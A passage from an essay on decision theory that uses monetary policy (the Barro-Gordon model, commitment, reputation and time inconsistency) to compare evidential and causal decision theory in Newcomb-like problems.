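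Ahmed can accept that behaviour is interdependent, since the 100 decisions in the table were interdependent too. Grafstein needs the dependence to remain even given everything the chooser knows. His paper *An Evidential Decision Theory of Turnout* suggests how it might. He writes that people can sometimes act out of character, but "a change of type is not something an agent simply wills into existence". A government that already knows it is the expansionist type can infer what the public expected, so its choice gives it no further evidence about those expectations. The choice does give it new evidence if it is still finding out what type it is. That kind of uncertainty seems more likely for an ordinary voter than for a central bank with a research department and decades of minutes.

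Bermúdez doubts that even voters treat their own votes as evidence of how others will vote. Ahmed had cited a survey from Canada's 1992 referendum, in which students who planned to vote Yes expected a larger Yes vote than students who planned to vote No. Bermúdez replied that the students need not have reasoned from their own votes, because some may have planned to vote Yes to join the side they expected to win.

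### What a genuine case would need

Neal disagrees with both Ahmed and Bermúdez about whether Newcomb's own problem could arise in real life, and describes predictors who could operate with present-day methods. Such a predictor sorts people into categories and predicts each person's choice from what others in the same category have done. Neal lists thirteen conditions for a valid case. The government's case has most trouble with these five:

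| Neal's condition | The government's case |
|---|---|
| The prediction comes before the chooser deliberates | True of wages under contract, but markets revise their forecasts while the government is deliberating |
| The predictor is about equally accurate for both choices | Doubtful, since people may foresee expansion better than restraint (Neal treats equal accuracy as a simplification) |
| The chooser knows the set-up and the predictor's accuracy | Doubtful, since economists dispute how much a surprise expansion adds to employment |
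| Nothing else the chooser knows changes that accuracy, given the choice | False if the government knows the forecasters' evidence or the forecast itself |
| Only the outcome of this one choice matters | False for a government that will choose again |

The fourth condition is incompatible with Ahmed's claim unless the predictor does no better than chance. If the public is 70 percent accurate *given everything the government knows*, the probability that it expected restraint is 70 percent if the government restrains and 30 percent if it expands. Ahmed says these two numbers must be equal. If the government has good data on public expectations, Ahmed is much closer to the truth, and Broome's description of the case as a "perfect example" is hard to defend.

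Neal's approach suggests how a government could meet the condition. Neal repairs the game-show story by making the contestant a new student who considers herself typical but does not yet know what other philosophy students choose. Suppose, similarly, that a new monetary committee is about to vote for the first time. The unions have studied how people with similar careers tend to vote, and have settled their wage claims accordingly. The members have not seen that research or any survey of expectations, do not know one another's views, and have no reason to think themselves unusual. Their vote could then be strong evidence of what the unions expected, though it would stop being so if they saw a good survey. The members would also have to treat this decision as the only one they will make. Otherwise they would have a different reason for restraint, because next year's wage negotiators will have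 seen what they did.

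## Can the government escape by binding itself or by guarding its reputation?

A government can change what the public will expect if it acts early enough. It can bind itself to a policy before firms and unions agree on wages, or build a record for later negotiators to look at. To assess how much either helps, economists often start from the model in Barro and Gordon's *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), which Broome cited. In this model the government can choose any rate of inflation, instead of only expanding or holding steady.

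### What discretion costs

In each period the government tries to keep the following cost as low as possible:

cost = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. The first term is the harm that inflation does, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, which increases employment and, Barro and Gordon add, reduces the real value of the government's debt. The American government owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to it, more than the $8 billion it raised that year by creating money. Barro and Gordon were less confident about the first term, and conceded that economists had no very convincing account of why inflation is so harmful.

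A government with discretion takes πᵉ as fixed. Raising inflation slightly then adds harm at the rate *a*π and benefit at the rate *b*, so the government should stop where the two are equal, at π = *b*/*a*. Expected inflation does not appear in this answer. The same rate is best whatever people expect, which is the dominance argument again, applied to a whole range of policies. With *a* = *b* = 1, the best rate is 1, and the costs of choosing it or choosing zero are:

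| | The public expects 0 | The public expects 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of 0 | No change: 0 | Depression: 1 |
| Inflation of 1 | Increased employment: −0.5 | Inflation: 0.5 |

Lower costs are better, so these costs give Broome's ranking. Inflating lowers the cost by 0.5 in either column. But people who know *a* and *b* can do the same calculation, so they expect inflation of 1, the government produces it, and the cost is 0.5 in every period. If the government could have guaranteed zero inflation before people formed their expectations, the cost would have been 0.

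EDT's case for restraint is weaker with these costs than with Ziegler's values. If the public's forecast accuracy is *p*, restraint costs 1 − *p* on average and inflation costs *p* − 0.5. EDT therefore favours restraint only when *p* is above 0.75, and favours inflation when *p* is 0.7.

That threshold exists only because the government has two rates to choose from. Suppose it can choose any rate, and each extra point of inflation it chooses is evidence that people expected *k* points more. EDT then recommends inflation of (*b*/*a*)(1 − *k*). This equals the CDT answer when *k* is 0, is zero when *k* is 1, and lies between the two for values of *k* in between. So if the government can choose any rate, even a slight dependence makes the two theories disagree slightly.

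### "Why ain'cha rich?"

A government that follows CDT loses 0.5 in every period, while one that restrains itself loses nothing if people foresee its restraint. Followers of EDT have long used this kind of comparison to argue against CDT. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) sets out a version by Ahmed and Huw Price, who object that everyone can see in advance that one-boxers will do better on average.

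In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis gave the two-boxers' usual reply, which is that they never had the chance to choose the million because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Similarly, when the CDT government chooses, the wage contracts already allow for inflation, so it can choose only between costs of 0.5 and 1, and it takes the lower one. Lewis's phrase fits the government less well, because unions accept small wage rises when they expect stable prices, not as a reward to anyone. But the reply requires only that the better outcomes are no longer available.

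Lewis did not expect this to move his opponents, and called the dispute a standoff. He imagined a predictor that changes sides and announces that it will leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standards. No predictor could carry this out, because once people believe that a choice comes with a million dollars, EDT recommends that choice. Followers of EDT can therefore deny that a predictor could ever make them foreseeably poor for being rational.

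Weatherson found a game with more than one step in which this happens. Only the player sees how a fair coin lands. The player announces "up" or "down", and a demon that has predicted the player's strategy then guesses how the coin fell. After heads, "up" pays at least 40 and "down" pays nothing, so everyone says "up". After tails, a follower of EDT says "down", confident that the demon foresaw this, and collects 44. But this strategy always reveals how the coin fell, so after heads the demon guesses correctly and the player gets 40, when a wrong guess would have paid 400. The player averages 42. Some versions of CDT recommend saying "up" every time, so the demon learns nothing from the announcement and the player averages 127.

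Weatherson does not conclude that those versions are right. If the prize were below 60 instead of 400, the follower of EDT would win more on average, but the size of the prize has no bearing on what to do after tails, the only point where the theories differ. Average winnings show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, but they are a poor test of a choice made later.

Ahmed has objected that in an earlier example of this kind, by Ian Wells, the followers of the two theories were not in equivalent situations. Weatherson replies that they are not in equivalent situations in Newcomb's problem either, since one expects a full box and the other an empty one. I think this is right, and it applies to governments too, since a trusted government and a distrusted one face different wage contracts. In a dialogue in Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer proposes judging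 rationality by the wealth people *create* in the long run, not the wealth they have. By that measure the distrusted government does well, because it starts in a bad position and improves it by 0.5.

### Binding the government first

A trusted government still does better, and CDT can recommend becoming one if there is time. Like parliament's choice of a governor, a law that makes inflation impossible affects what people will expect if it comes before wage talks begin. A government that follows CDT should be willing to accept a loss of up to 0.5 per period to have such a law. Neal similarly points out that, in the box version, what people think *before* the being makes its prediction could influence that prediction, so a proper Newcomb problem must leave them ample time to think afterwards.

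A government that follows EDT may need the law just as much. If Ahmed is right that the government already has the forecasters' evidence, it will inflate too and end up with the same loss of 0.5. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Followers of CDT and EDT alike take both boxes whatever they see, so they can expect $11,000 if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time. Either would gladly bind themselves in advance to take only the box with the million if they saw the money in it, because that would raise their expected winnings to $990,010.

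Giving up an option can help a government, even though *discretion* also allows it to choose zero inflation. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, describe discretion as the kind of rule that gives no guarantees about what the government will do later. *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* explains why the missing guarantee matters. An extra option, even a dominant one, can leave a player worse off because other people change their expectations when they know the player has it.

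A sincere promise would not be enough. In the philosopher Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays you at midnight for intending to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. Since you can already see that you will have no reason to drink it, you may be unable to form the intention. Even an honest finance minister has the same difficulty intending not to inflate if he or she can see that inflation will be the best policy once the unions have signed.

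Instead of passing a law, a government could hand the decision to someone who gains nothing from surprises. Samadi, Montakhab and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum Barro-Gordon Game in Monetary Economics*, compare a "weak" policymaker, who has the costs described above, with a "strong" one, who gains nothing from a surprise. For the strong policymaker, zero inflation is best whatever people expect, so there is no Newcomb problem, but the public must know who is in charge. Rich countries have mostly relied on independent central banks and inflation targets, an approach New Zealand pioneered. Baddeley (2019), in *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy*, notes that penalties for central bankers who miss their targets have proved hard to apply, which suggests that the binding is only partial.

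None of this helps a government that never bound itself and now faces contracts that allow for inflation, because CDT advised committing before those contracts were made. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* considers an agent in this position who realises that it would have liked to commit, and acts as if it had. *Functional decision theory*, a rival to both EDT and CDT, supports this. Roughly, it advises agents to follow the best general policy, even after they have learned facts that make another act more profitable.

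How demanding this is for the government depends on what people expected. If the unions trusted it and accepted small wage rises, honoring that trust gives a loss of 0 instead of −0.5. If they expected inflation, restraint gives a loss of 1 instead of 0.5, and the government suffers a depression for the sake of a commitment it didn't make and nobody believed in. A defender can say that governments which reliably reason this way will seldom face contracts based on expected inflation. That is a good argument for being such a government, but the government in the example already faces these contracts, and its restraint will not change them.

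### Guarding a reputation

The government's restraint may change the *next* contracts. Barro and Gordon suppose that people trust the government to keep to its announced inflation rate as long as inflation in the previous period was what they expected. If the government surprises them, they expect the discretionary rate, *b*/*a*, for one period, and then trust it again. A period lasts as long as the government can benefit from a surprise, such as until the current wage contracts run out.

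Let *q*, a number below 1, be the weight the government gives to the next period relative to this one. With *a* = *b* = 1 and a promise of zero inflation, the government gains 0.5 now by cheating and loses 0.5 in the next period, which it counts as only 0.5*q*, so it cheats. People can work this out, so the promise is not credible.

A less ambitious promise can be. If the announced rate is π, the two sides of the calculation are

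gain from cheating = (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − π)²

loss from cheating = *q*(*a*/2)[(*b*/*a*)² − π²]

As π rises from zero, the gain at first falls faster than the loss. Setting them equal and dividing both by (*a*/2)(*b*/*a* − π) leaves *b*/*a* − π = *q*(*b*/*a* + π), so the lowest rate the government can sustain is

π = (*b*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

Suppose discretion would produce inflation of 9 percent and *q*, the weight the government gives to the next period, is 0.8. The lowest sustainable rate is then 9 × 0.2/1.8 = 1 percent. The harm from inflation depends on its square, so the harm at 1 percent is 1/81 of the harm at 9 percent. In this example, reputation prevents nearly as much harm as a binding law would. It prevents less when a government cares mainly about the present, as Barro and Gordon expect governments to do in wartime. If *q* falls to 0.5, the lowest sustainable rate rises to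 3 percent. Baddeley finds that policymakers with a *present bias*, who give extra weight to the present, can sustain a narrower range of targets. If such a bias reduced *q* from 0.8 to 0.56, the lowest sustainable rate would be about 2.5 percent.

The result depends heavily on how long people stay suspicious. If they forgave the government at once, it would lose nothing by breaking its word, and inflation would return to 9 percent. If they never forgave it, it could sustain zero inflation whenever *q* was at least 0.5. Each pattern of trust can be rational, since people who expect 9 percent after a breach will get 9 percent. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to tell which pattern will arise. Even if suspicion lasts exactly one period, the government can sustain any rate from 1 to 9 percent. Barro and Gordon arrive at 1 percent by letting the government announce the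 rate that suits it best.

There must also be no known last period. In a last period the government has no reputation to protect, so it inflates, and people expect it to. Its conduct in the period before can't change that expectation, so it inflates then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A chance that the arrangement will end does less damage, because it only lowers *q*.

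Reputation can even justify the outcome that Broome ranked last. Suppose *a* is 1, and *b* is 0.5 in quiet years and 1.5 in equally common emergencies. People form their expectations before they know which kind of year is coming, but the government knows when it acts. Barro and Gordon show that the ideal rule, ignoring the temptation to break it, is inflation of −0.5 in quiet years and 0.5 in emergencies, so people expect zero on average. The loss is 0.375 in each quiet year, because prices fall unexpectedly, and −0.625 in each emergency, for an average of −0.125. Holding inflation at zero every year would give a loss of 0. The government accepts the loss in quiet years so that people will not expect inflation on average, and a surprise will still work in emergencies, when it is most valuable. Rules that a government can sustain have the same feature in a weaker form.

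### Is a repeated choice still a Newcomb problem?

In all these calculations the government restrains itself because of the effects of its choice. Expansion is still better for the current period, whatever people now expect, but it also raises expected inflation in the next period. The dominance argument therefore fails if the government cares about the future, and CDT recommends restraint whenever the loss of trust outweighs the gain from a surprise.

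Neal's condition that only one choice matters excludes concern for reputation from Newcomb's problem. J. L. Mackie, whom Neal cites, likewise thought that repeated play was not in the spirit of the problem. It is hard to learn much about decision theory from how central banks behave, because a bank that holds prices steady year after year might be following EDT, or it might be following CDT and protecting its reputation.

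The original problem can still arise when the game is repeated. If the threatened loss of trust is slightly too small to deter a breach, CDT recommends the breach. EDT may not, because a breach would also be evidence about *today's* expectations. A government in its last period would face the original problem in full, provided its choice was still evidence about the public's forecast.

### The public as a player

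The public's expectation depends on what the government has good reason to do. Game theory therefore treats the public as a second player, whereas so far we have treated its expectation as a state of the world with a probability attached, such as rain. In the version that Samadi and colleagues use, the public loses whenever its forecast is wrong. The weak policymaker's best reply to any forecast is to inflate, and the public's best reply to that is to expect inflation. Those two choices form the only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own.

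This explains why discretion ends in expected inflation without assuming any particular forecasting record, since forecast accuracy now follows from the reasoning. It also removes the resemblance to Newcomb's problem. Because the public always expects inflation, the government's choice is no evidence of what the public expects, and EDT agrees with CDT. Neal observes that perfectly rational people would all choose alike, which would make the predictor's task trivial. The original problem requires people who choose differently and a predictor who can tell them apart.

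Another way to turn the problem into a game is to doubt that the prediction really comes first. Suppose you think there is a probability *s* that the being can see your actual choice and fill the second box accordingly. Let *r* be the small prize and *R* the large one. If the being can respond, taking one box is better by *R* − *r*; if it cannot, taking both is better by *r*. One box is the better choice when

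*s*(*R* − *r*) ≥ (1 − *s*)*r*, or *s* ≥ *r*/*R*.

With the usual prizes, *r*/*R* is 0.001, so a one-in-a-thousand suspicion that the choice can affect the contents is enough to favour taking one box. Many sensible people may take one box because they don't quite believe that the contents are fixed. But the original story says they certainly are, so this doubt changes the problem, and with enough of it CDT also recommends one box. In monetary policy, *s* would be the chance that firms and unions can revise their contracts once they see what the government has done. With Ziegler's values, restraint is better when *s* is at least 1/9. This is also how much the government's choice had to shift its opinion of the forecast in the earlier calculation, because a chance of influencing the forecast affects the result in the same way as evidence about it.

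An economist may say that Newcomb's problem is simply a case of time inconsistency. On this view, you should bind yourself to take one box before the prediction is made, but if you haven't done so by the time it is made, you should take both. The two answers seem to conflict only because people forget to say when they are asking the question. This view does explain why someone can advise a parliament to outlaw inflation and also advise a central banker who isn't bound by such a law to produce it.

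But followers of EDT reject the second answer. They say that you should take one box even after the prediction, so pointing out that the prediction has already been made does not address their argument. Economists usually say to treat expectations as given, but that already assumes CDT is right. If a government follows EDT and regards its own choice as perfect evidence of what people expected, so that *k* is 1, zero inflation is its best choice both before and after the wage talks. It therefore has no time inconsistency.
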